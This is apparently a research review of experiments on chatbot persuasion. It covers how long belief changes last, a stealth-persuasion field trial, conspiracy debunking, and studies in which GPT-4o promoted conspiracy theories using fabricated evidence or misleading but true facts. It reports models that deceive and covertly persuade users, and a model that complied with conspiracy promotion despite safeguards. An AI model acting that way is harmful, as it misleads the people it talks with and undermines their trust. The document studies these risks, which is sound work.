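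*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is the only study here that reports a larger effect at follow-up than right after the conversation. According to Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026), the study was within-subject, so each participant served as their own comparison. Fifty-three people rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment and four with a neutral one. Their judgments shifted in the direction the persuasive chatbot argued for, and the shift was larger two weeks later.

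The increase could be real, since someone might keep thinking about a moral question after the conversation and become more convinced. But 53 people is a small sample, even for a design that gets more information from each person than a comparison of separate groups does. If the average shift were as large as the standard deviation of people's shifts, which would be a big effect, the 95% interval around it would run from about 0.67 to 1.33 standard deviations. An unchanged effect could easily look somewhat larger at the second measurement.

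The researchers also removed outliers. This can be reasonable, but it reduces the spread of the data, which makes a standardised effect look larger. In a sample this small, one or two exclusions can also change a result. Another problem is that some control ratings later fell, which narrowed the gap between the conditions.

The study supports the claim that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments can last two weeks. It is much too small to show that this influence grows with time, or to outweigh the evidence of decay from political studies with thousands of participants.

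### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues by stealth

All of these experiments used conversations designed to persuade, whereas ordinary users mostly ask chatbots for help with something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested the effect of persuasion hidden inside ordinary use. Kalla, who also co-wrote the canvassing study, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups in a preregistered field experiment.

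One group used a chatbot built for the experiment. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group did the same and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The first shift would move someone at the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st, and the second to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

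The open conversation came at the end, so 0.36 is probably an immediate effect of the kind that survey experiments report, and some of it would presumably fade. The stealth figure measures the remaining effect of arguments spread over eight weeks, including early ones whose effects had already had time to fade. If Kalla had measured the third group again a month later, the ratio between the two figures might well have been smaller than ten.

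The stealth effect may also have been zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the difference between two of them would have a standard error of roughly 0.044 before any adjustment for earlier attitudes. The estimate of 0.034 would then be less than one standard error from zero. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 0.12, would be a third of the effect of the open conversation.

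Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument about politics. This is persuasive for the way most people use chatbots now. Someone who wants a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet gives the chatbot few openings to discuss economic policy, and a good argument that seldom comes up won't persuade many people. But the small effect does not show that hidden arguments are weak when people encounter them. An operator unwilling to wait for an opening could have the chatbot raise the subject itself, at the risk that users notice and leave.

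Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations could sustain or add to an effect that fades between them. The stealth group is the closest test of this so far. Its result is discouraging for would-be persuaders, but eight weeks of passing remarks are a poor substitute for regular sustained arguments, such as a 14-minute one every two weeks.

Campaigns that use chatbots openly have trouble getting people to talk to them. A partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm that says it has trained an AI to deep canvass, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that the firm had sent over 3 million text messages and had over 35,000 conversations with voters, or a little more than one conversation per hundred messages. If each conversation had the full 21-point effect, the average effect per message would be about a quarter of a point, before any fading. Advertisements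 take much less of a voter's time. In the second experiment of *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), with 5,267 participants, campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, made a similar but more cautious argument two months earlier. If AI were swinging large numbers of votes, someone would probably have noticed by now. But an effect of a quarter of a point, or even one point, would be nearly impossible to see in election results, so the failure to see one is little evidence that it doesn't exist.

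### Why debunking seems to last longer

Effects in the table are in points on a 0–100 scale unless another unit is given. SD stands for standard deviation.

| Study | Topic | Immediate effect | Time to follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies, with GPT-4o | about 10 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | almost 4 towards Harris, over 2 towards Trump | 1 month | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
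| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | British policies | 12.9 | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 (14%) |
| Same study, human persuaders | British policies | 7.3 | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 (5%), not distinguishable from zero |
| Same study, AI's lead over canvassers | Donations from a £1 bonus | 14.7 pence | about 4.5 months | 1.4 pence, not distinguishable from zero |
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral scenarios, 53 people | shift towards the chatbot's view | 2 weeks | larger shift than at first |
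| Kalla, open conversation | An economic policy | 0.36 SD | – | – |
| Kalla, stealth persuasion | An economic policy | 0.034 SD over eight weeks | – | – |

The length of the follow-up explains some of these differences, such as why less of the effect remained after ten months than after one. But it can't explain why the effects of debunking lasted better than those of political persuasion. The conspiracy follow-up came later than the one-month political follow-ups, and more of the effect still remained, even under pessimistic assumptions about dropout.

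A more promising explanation is that conspiracy theories are mostly claims of fact, while policy views are mostly judgments of value. A person who learns why the flag in the moon-landing footage seems to wave can use that answer whenever the flag comes up again. Someone who hears five good arguments for a higher minimum wage has to weigh them against everything else they think about wages, jobs and fairness. When they forget a few of the arguments, their view drifts back to where it was. If this is right, people should still believe the facts they learned in a political conversation even after their attitude has reverted.

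None of the studies in the table reports a test of that prediction. There is also some evidence against the simple version of the explanation, that a change is short-lived just because it is evaluative. Deep canvassing changed an evaluative attitude for three months, and the moral-judgment study found no fading after two weeks, though that is limited evidence.

What people hear after the conversation could matter as much as its content. Candidates and newspapers keep arguing about taxes and immigration, and half of what a voter hears may contradict the chatbot. In an ordinary month, few people hear a new argument that the moon landing was staged, unless they spend time with others who believe it. Someone who checks a debunking later will also mostly find support for it, because the facts favour one side, while someone who looks further into a policy will find respectable arguments against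 whatever the chatbot told them. A smaller share of the initial effect lasted in the American election experiment, which took place during a campaign, than in the British policy experiments. That fits this explanation, but the American estimate is so uncertain that the two shares may not really differ.

Nobody has tested the exposure explanation directly either. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning some participants to receive opposing messages in the weeks after the dialogue and comparing their follow-up ratings with everyone else's. They could also ask former conspiracy believers how much conspiracy material they still see, though that would only show a correlation.

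Differences in design may account for part of the gap. The debunking dialogues addressed beliefs that participants had described themselves, while researchers usually chose the proposition in the political studies. Someone who has explained a belief at length and read a reply to that explanation may remember the reply better than someone who argued about one of ten policies on a list. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point to the immediate effect on policy views. People might still remember personalised arguments better, which a measure taken on the day would not show.

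Persistence is also calculated differently in the conspiracy and political studies. The political studies' figures for the share of the effect retained are based on comparisons with a control group, but the main conspiracy result is not. If belief generally fell over the two months, that could have hidden a small rebound among treated participants. However, the gap between treated participants and controls also stayed large, so this could explain only a small part of the difference in persistence.

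The 2026 study came close to a fair test of one possible explanation, that AI conversations are unusually forgettable. Human and AI persuaders argued about the same proposals with people recruited in the same way, and the human persuaders' effects faded at least as much. The most useful experiment for testing the other explanations would have the same participants discuss one false factual belief and one policy with the same model, then compare changes in both with a control group after one, three and ten months.

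## Experiments on which parts of the dialogue change the belief

A participant in a debunking dialogue gets facts, a patient listener, a machine that seems to have no stake in the matter, and a lot of text, any of which could change a belief. If people change their minds by weighing reasons, most of the effect should disappear when the model stops giving reasons and remain when other features of the conversation change.

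### Removing one ingredient at a time

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand randomly assigned conspiracy believers to eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4. The current version of the paper has 1,290 participants, while an earlier preprint had 1,297.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
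| Inform only | The model had to describe the evidence accurately, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model kept its replies brief, which halved the number of words | 13.8 |
| Announced aim | Participants read beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Participants read that they and the AI would try to persuade each other | 11.9 |
| General statement | The sentence they rated left out their own specific evidence | 13.3 |
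| Early rating | They rated the belief before writing out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the baseline, with an effect 7.2 points smaller (95% credible interval 2.8 to 11.4). In this version, the researchers told the model not to use counterevidence, alternative explanations or critical thinking, but to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

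The earlier preprint called the result without facts a null effect, and later papers such as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describe the effect as having disappeared. The current estimate of 3.8 points is above zero (1.4 to 6.3). Some of this effect is probably regression to the mean. The first experiment had no control group, but in the second, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had chatted only about an irrelevant topic.

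This is good evidence that the debunking effect depends heavily on factual argument, but weaker evidence that nothing else matters. Each comparison with the baseline could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect, so several other features might each contribute 2 or 3 points without being detected. The version without facts also differed from the baseline in other ways. The chatbot called the participant's theory false, ignored the evidence they gave and told them a story, which is irritating, and a more skilful emotional appeal might do better.

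The version with the announced aim is a weaker test of the AI's apparent neutrality than Costello and colleagues suggest. They describe it as removing that neutrality, but they only added a sentence about the AI's aim to the standard instructions, which still asked participants to remember that "the AI is neutral and non-judgmental". Participants were therefore told both that the AI would argue against them and that it was neutral.

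The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. A single message that responded to the participant's reasons kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (58% to 101%). Political conversations seem to gain somewhat more from the exchange. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a written message alone had about 71% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o and about 66% with GPT-4.5. In both cases, most of the effect doesn't require a conversation, but it may require a reply to the person's own reasons. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues on the Trump and Kirk shootings, giving everyone the same list of facts had much less effect than the dialogue.

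Costello, Pennycook and Rand also looked at what the model wrote in the first experiment. Belief fell 4.85 points further for each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal in the model's first message. Citing sources and experts had a similar association (3.24 points), while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had almost none. When asked what had persuaded them, participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the facts and logic.

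Both findings fit the experimental result but add less support than they seem to. The researchers did not randomise how much rebuttal each message contained within a version of the dialogue, and a theory with an obvious flaw gives the model more to rebut and may also be easier to give up. People's explanations of why they changed their minds are also unreliable, since it is more respectable to say that the facts persuaded them than that the model sounded sure of itself.

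A better sign of reflection would be if people who are generally willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence changed more. Costello and colleagues measured this trait in participants in the first *Science* experiment about 12 days after the dialogue. The effect was 3.7 points larger (0.5 to 7.0) for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, but the Bayes factor was 1.09, so the data were almost as likely if there was no link. People might also rate themselves as more open-minded because a chatbot had persuaded them, although average scores were about the same in the treated and control groups.

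### An AI or a human expert

People might accept the model's arguments because they see AI as impartial or unusually knowledgeable. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this by telling some of its 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert", though all of them talked with GPT-4o. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Of the participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

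Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. The study had no control group, so some of these declines may not be due to the dialogue. In the "expert" group, 45% wrote comments that clearly treated their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, against 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

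Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell more when participants thought they were debating a person instead of an AI. Both groups debated a chatbot with the same prompt, but the researchers told one group that it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Compared with controls, belief fell by 7.9 points among those told they were debating an AI and by 13.8 points among those told they were debating a person. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their beliefs more.

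The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, apparently about a third of the human-label group, because they doubted that they were talking to a human. These people may have been harder to persuade, and no comparable exclusion applied to the AI group. If they had been included and had changed only as much as the people who knew it was an AI, the human label's advantage would shrink from about 6 points to 4. If they had not changed at all, it would shrink to less than 2. In the other study, 45% clearly believed that the expert was human. If the label affected only those people, a 6-point effect on them would have averaged less than 3 points across the group, which the study could easily have missed.

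Evidence from other studies also suggests that the source matters somewhat. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three of their experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people led to see a model as politically biased rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger of two treatments.

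Relying on the source can be reasonable. Someone who can't check a claim about the melting point of steel has to decide whether to believe whoever makes it, and apparent neutrality is a sensible thing to consider. But in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, falsely labeling the model as human made it more persuasive, even though the model and its instructions were the same, so those participants were considering something relevant but were wrong about it.

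### Asking questions instead of giving answers

A chatbot could also leave the reasoning to the participant. In street epistemology, one person asks another why they hold a belief and how reliable their way of reaching it is, without arguing against the belief. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that used some of these techniques (*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*). It asked people for their reasons and then discussed their reservations, without introducing facts or statistics.

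The researchers surveyed 2,036 Americans and chose a conspiracy theory that each participant had rated at least 6 on a 0–10 agreement scale. One group then talked with the chatbot, a second wrote down their reservations about the theory, and a third wrote down their reasons for believing it. A fourth group wrote down their reservations about an ordinary statement about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. People who had agreed with none of the statements they saw did not do a task.

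Agreement fell significantly in all four groups, and no group differed significantly from any other, so the chatbot had no detectable advantage over a blank text box. Meyer and colleagues did not include a group that received counterarguments, so their experiment can't show whether people's own reflection reduces belief in conspiracy theories as much as the model's arguments did in *Just the Facts*.

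They also did not include a group that did nothing, so some of the fall in agreement may be regression to the mean. Suspiciously, writing down reasons *for* a theory lowered agreement with it, and agreement with statements about food fell about as much as agreement with conspiracy theories. Regression would produce both patterns, but so would a real effect in which thinking about almost any belief makes people less certain of it.

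The early-rating version in *Just the Facts* tests one of these tasks more cleanly, because it randomised whether people rated their belief before or after writing out their evidence. The first rating averaged 82.5 among people who rated before writing and 80.5 among those who rated after, a difference of 2 points that was not significant (−1.0 to 5.0). So explaining why you believe a theory probably lowers your confidence by a few points at most. A debunking dialogue has a much larger effect, so it must do more than make people examine their own reasons.

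Meyer and colleagues found no significant change among people who said it was extremely important that their view of the statement was accurate, or among the most conspiracy-minded third. The result for the first group is surprising if the tasks work by making people reason carefully. The researchers suspect that people who were already sure of a belief used the accuracy question to say that the belief was accurate.

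They argue that prompting reflection respects people's autonomy and avoids manipulation, but warn that someone could use it to weaken true beliefs. The food result makes this a serious concern. A chatbot that only asks questions still controls which belief it questions and whether it asks about reasons or doubts. If its questions lower confidence in beliefs regardless of how well supported they are, the operator's choice of belief matters more than the quality of the person's reasons. That fits the definition of shaping, even though the person came up with every argument.

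### True claims and false claims

None of the conspiracy-belief experiments described so far varied whether the model's facts were true. The political experiments are more informative about whether accuracy matters, because the models in them often got facts wrong.

In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

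The gap between 89% and 75% is not conclusive by itself, because there were only 13 groups and any fact-checking mistakes would make accurate claims look like a worse predictor than they are. But the researchers also asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Even if half of the variation in each measure were random, the true correlation would be only about 0.10. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

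Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that the most persuasive of eight strategies, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, often made models less accurate. This strategy was 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the instruction to use facts, compared with 78% under the others. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

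The researchers then estimated the results of using the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. These conversations contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in a typical conversation. This amounts to more than six inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims increased persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive either, but this raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of systematic lying. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts making errors. Participants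 didn't penalise it for those errors.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations in the 2026 paper for why more claims would persuade people, but their data can't separate them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. The first two explanations are compatible with people weighing what they read, while the third describes a shortcut.

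The short replies in *Just the Facts* are some evidence against the shortcut, at least for conspiracy theories. They cut the number of claims per conversation by about a third, from 26.2 to 17.7, yet belief fell by 2.7 points more than in the baseline (interval −1.5 to 6.9). In the 2025 political experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion, so 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. A reduction that large is outside the interval. However, the two projects counted claims differently. If only specific factual claims count, the expected reduction is about 1.4 points, which is just inside the interval.

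### Whether lasting change implies careful thought

Costello and colleagues infer from lasting belief changes that people thought carefully about the arguments. They rely on the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It is one of several dual-process theories, which describe two ways of responding to a persuasive message.

People who are motivated and able to think about a message examine its arguments, change their minds mainly if those arguments seem good, and connect the new view with other things they know. People who are tired, rushed or uninterested rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Most cases fall somewhere in between. The theory predicts that changes based on careful thought will last longer, because the person can recall the reasons for the new view or work them out again.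 A change based on a cue has little to support it once the person forgets the cue.

Even if the theory is right that careful thought makes belief changes last, a lasting change is good evidence of careful thought only if changes made without much thought rarely last. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all belief changes come from careful thought, and that 60% of these last two months, compared with 30% of the others. Two thirds of the lasting changes would then come from careful thought, so persistence would be some evidence of thought but would leave considerable doubt about any one person. Nobody has measured the real percentages for AI dialogues.

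In the 2026 study, the AI's long, rapid messages kept at least as large a share of their effect as the human persuaders' slower ones. This is only moderate evidence against using persistence as a measure of thought, because Hackenburg and colleagues inferred how much people thought from message length and speed. Participants could take as long as they liked over a long message, and some may have looked at their phones during the roughly 95 seconds a debater took to reply. The AI and human persuaders also differed in more than speed. The study allows a better comparison, because some participants talked with an AI that wrote at human speed and length. If the slowed AI's effects lasted no longer than the fast one's, it would be hard to argue that slower exchanges produce more durable changes.

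Evidence about sources can't show how carefully people thought either. Dual-process theories usually predict that people rely less on the source when a topic matters to them personally. Ballot and colleagues found a large effect of the source on a topic they consider personally relevant. They suggest that people who care about getting the answer right may consider the source as well as the arguments. If so, sensitivity to the source could be a sign of more thought.

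A traditional test of careful thought varies the quality of the arguments. If people are thinking carefully, strong arguments should persuade them much more than weak ones. The version of the dialogue without facts comes close to this test, but it removed arguments altogether. An experiment would test the link between careful thought and persistence directly if it gave some people good arguments and others superficially similar bad ones, then followed up with both groups.

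### What participants can judge for themselves

The model said, among other things, that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. A man who thinks the waving flag proves that NASA faked the landings can work out for himself that a rod would explain why the flag stood out from the pole, but he can't tell from the conversation whether there was one. If the model had invented the rod, his reasoning would have been just as good, and he would have changed his mind just as much.

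In *Just the Facts*, specific factual claims made up 47% of the model's distinct claims in the first experiment and 37% in the second. Steps of reasoning made up only 4% with GPT-4 and 16% with GPT-5.2. One example is the argument that a faked moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for more than fifty years. A participant can assess much of that argument without looking anything up.

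The experiments therefore support a limited version of the rational account. Participants respond to the content of an argument, and appeals without evidence persuade them much less. But they respond to evidence as the model presents it, and the low correlation between false claims and suspicion suggests that they rarely notice when that evidence is false. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* found that dialogues with AI lowered belief in misinformation but did not leave people with a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

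People also can't check most of what doctors, newspapers and encyclopedias tell them. Trusting those sources is reasonable when someone with the relevant knowledge would object to a false claim, but in a private conversation with a chatbot, usually nobody else is there to object. In the debunking dialogues in *Science*, almost all of the model's claims were true, so participants who followed the apparent evidence mostly ended up closer to the truth. Following the apparent evidence would have been much less reliable in the most persuasive political conversations, where nearly a third of the checkable claims were wrong.

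## Evidence on whether people stand by the change

The follow-ups show that people endorse the new belief in the limited sense that they still hold it. For example, someone who rates a conspiracy theory at 20 out of 100 two months after a debunking dialogue still thinks it is probably false. The follow-ups give much less evidence on whether people endorse the way their minds were changed. Their published outcomes are later ratings and, in one case, a second donation, which don't show whether participants were glad of the change or regretted it, or how they would explain it.

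The published evidence for lasting change does not depend on whether participants approved of the change, though researchers may have asked them without publishing the answers. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes participants in the *Science* study as "nearly as skeptical" after two months, which refers only to their beliefs. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, likewise describes the outcomes of the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories as ratings of belief and favourability. In one of that experiment's control groups, researchers told participants that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy but gave no counterarguments. This helps to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of disapproval, but it doesn't show what people thought of having their minds changed.

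More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told people afterwards that an AI had misled them, and from real conversations in which users expressed satisfaction or regret.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a dialogue that either promoted or debunked it. Starting with uncertain people allowed a fair comparison of the two directions, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways.

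| Study | Model | Participants | Promoting dialogue | Debunking dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The last two columns give the average change in belief on the 0–100 scale. In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers allowed the model to lie. Average belief in Study 1 started at 55, so a promoting dialogue moved the average participant from uncertain to fairly inclined to believe, while a debunking dialogue moved them about as far toward disbelief. The two effects did not differ significantly in size (a difference of 1.5 points, interval −0.95 to 4.01). Both effects also spread to conspiracy theories the dialogue had not covered.

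Standard GPT-4o attempted to promote conspiracy theories about as often as the version without safeguards. It did so in 97% of promoting dialogues in both studies.

The claim that the promoting and debunking effects are equal assumes that a conversation about something irrelevant would not have changed belief. The experiments had no control group to test this, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups. Random assignment supports the 25.7-point gap between the two groups in Study 1, but not its division into a rise of 13.6 points and a fall of 12.1. If an irrelevant conversation would have lowered belief by 1.4 points, as it did in *Just the Facts*, the promoting effect would be 15.0 points and the debunking effect 10.7. However, that fall was among believers, whose ratings had more room to regress towards the mean than those of people who started near the middle.

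In Costello and colleagues' Study 1, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of the promoting group. They suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds by a lot, though they say this needs more research. Part of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 55 has to reach 95 to rise by 40 points but only 15 to fall by 40, and anyone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points at all.

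### How participants rated the model

Before they learned about any deception, participants rated the model they had talked with. In Study 1, the promoting model did better on three of the four measures.

- Its arguments scored 4.11 on a five-point scale of strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model.
- On a ten-point scale of how much new information the model had given, it scored 6.15, compared with 5.14.
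- On a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), it scored 0.83, compared with 0.41.
- Participants saw the two models as about equally unbiased.

The pattern was the same in Study 2. In Study 1, trust in AI rose in both groups, but more after a promoting dialogue (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). The difference in Study 2 was not quite significant. In one sentence, the paper pools the studies and describes the ratings as favouring debunking, but this conflicts with the results of each study and with the abstract.

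These differences are modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the promoting group would have found the model more collaborative about six times in ten. But the version that argued for conspiracy theories got the higher ratings, so people's ratings are an unreliable way to recognise good influence. A company that tested both versions and kept the one users liked more would keep that version.

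Greater persuasion can't easily explain the promoting model's better ratings, since the two models changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgment while the promoting model confirmed it. The promoting model's higher score for new information may also be partly accurate, because any claims it invented would have been new to participants, whereas many people have already heard that the moon landings were real.

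Participants approved of the conversation before they knew how the model had tried to change their minds or that it was allowed to lie, so these ratings do not measure endorsement of the process. The researchers also did not ask whether participants approved of the change in their belief or regretted it.

### What happened after people learned about the deception

At the end of the promoting dialogues in the first three studies, the researchers told participants that the AI may have given them false information and that the study was about persuasion. Participants had to show that they understood this. They next talked with a second AI, which had the full text of the first conversation and instructions to rebut the false claims in it, and then rated the focal belief again.

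In Study 1, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after the promoting dialogue and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. One participant in the paper was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their rating rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o gave them fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction. Most people moved much less in both directions.

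This procedure is the closest these experiments come to a disclosure test, in which researchers tell people how their belief was changed and measure whether the change survives. On average, the change produced by the promoting dialogue did not survive, as one would expect if the model had misled people and they would reject its influence once they understood it.

However, participants both learned about the deception and heard detailed counterarguments from another AI, and either could have lowered belief. If disclosure alone had caused the fall, belief should have returned roughly to its starting point, but it ended lower, so the counterarguments probably contributed. A debunking dialogue could lower belief by about 12 points without any disclosure.

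The results are also compatible with people following whichever AI they had talked with last. In Study 1, the second AI was another copy of the model without safeguards, this time instructed to correct the record. Participants had just learned that an AI had misled them, yet on average they moved almost 20 points in the direction the second AI argued for. They may have had good reason to, since the researchers vouched for the correction. But the experiment can't show whether they assessed the new claims any more carefully than the old ones.

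Demand effects are a greater concern here than in the two-month follow-ups. Participants had just read that some of the AI's claims were false and had passed a check on this. They knew which answer the researchers considered correct, and they gave their final rating in the same session. Nobody asked them a week later whether they believed the theory again or what they thought of the experience.

A comparison between the groups also suggests that the correction left some of the promoting dialogue's effect in place. In Study 1, people who had only a debunking dialogue ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while people who had a promoting dialogue followed by the correction ended 5.8 points below theirs. In Study 2, the corresponding drops were 12.9 and 3.2 points. If the correction had erased the promoting dialogue's effect and then worked as well as a debunking dialogue, the two groups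 would have ended at about the same level. But the second AI may have argued less effectively, because its task was to rebut particular claims instead of the whole theory. Still, belief below the starting level does not prove that the promoting dialogue had stopped influencing people.

Study 4 is more informative because it reports the effect of correction in both groups. The correction reversed the effect of the promoting dialogue but preserved the effect of the debunking dialogue. The main text describes this result in words, and the numbers are in supplementary tables.

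This is some of the best evidence that people stand by the belief they reached through debunking after they learn more about how they came to it. But the test is uneven. Correcting the false claims in a dialogue that promotes a theory removes much of the case for the theory and gives people facts against it, whereas correcting a few mistakes in a debunking dialogue leaves most of the case against the theory intact. People could therefore have kept their new belief because they assessed the remaining reasons and found them good, or because nobody argued against it.

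### Telling the model to be truthful

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it had to take. The debunking effect hardly changed, while the promoting effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6).

An automated fact-checker with web access rated the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 40 as false. In promoting dialogues, 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's checkable claims were false without the instruction and 5.9% with it. In debunking dialogues, the share was low both without the instruction (4.5%) and with it (4.0%). This is expected because the same method classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true, so the model could make more accurate claims against them than for them.

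This fits the idea that people respond to the evidence in front of them, since a weaker honest case persuaded them less. But the improvement in Study 3 came from the model making fewer false claims, not from participants getting better at resisting them. In Studies 1 and 2, participants did not resist false claims well enough to give truth an advantage, which is consistent with other evidence that people rarely notice when a model's claims are inaccurate.

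An earlier version of the paper also reports that, under the truthfulness instruction, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed in about 15% of promoting dialogues. Some of these conversations began in favour of the theory but turned against it as the model presented accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in this group. With these conversations included, that version reports an average rise of 4.8 points, which implies a rise of about 8 points in the conversations where the model argued for the theory as instructed.

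An honest promoting dialogue therefore seems to keep around two thirds of the effect of one that is allowed to lie. The earlier version calls this a 67% reduction, but its averages show that about 67% of the effect remained. It also reports a gap of only 3.2 points between promoting and debunking among comparable conversations, which fits 67% remaining. Much of the instruction's benefit came from the model refusing to promote the theory or arguing against it instead, and less came from people finding a truthful case unconvincing.

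A model can mislead without saying anything false, for example by listing suspicious facts and leaving out their ordinary explanations. Psychologists call this paltering. In the earlier version's analysis of Study 3, belief still rose by 8.2 points among the quarter of promoting dialogues with the most accurate claims. A correction that only identifies false statements would have little to correct in these conversations. Someone who later checked every claim might conclude that the chatbot had been honest and approve of how it had changed their mind, without noticing what it had left out.

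### Newer models and social media posts

Study 4 had 1,272 of the 3,996 participants and tested several models newer than GPT-4o, which the other studies used. These models kept their normal safeguards but were allowed to lie. Across the models, Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth. GPT-5.2 was an exception because it almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Developers can evidently build a model that refuses this task, but GPT-4o's compliance shows that ordinary safeguards don't guarantee refusal.

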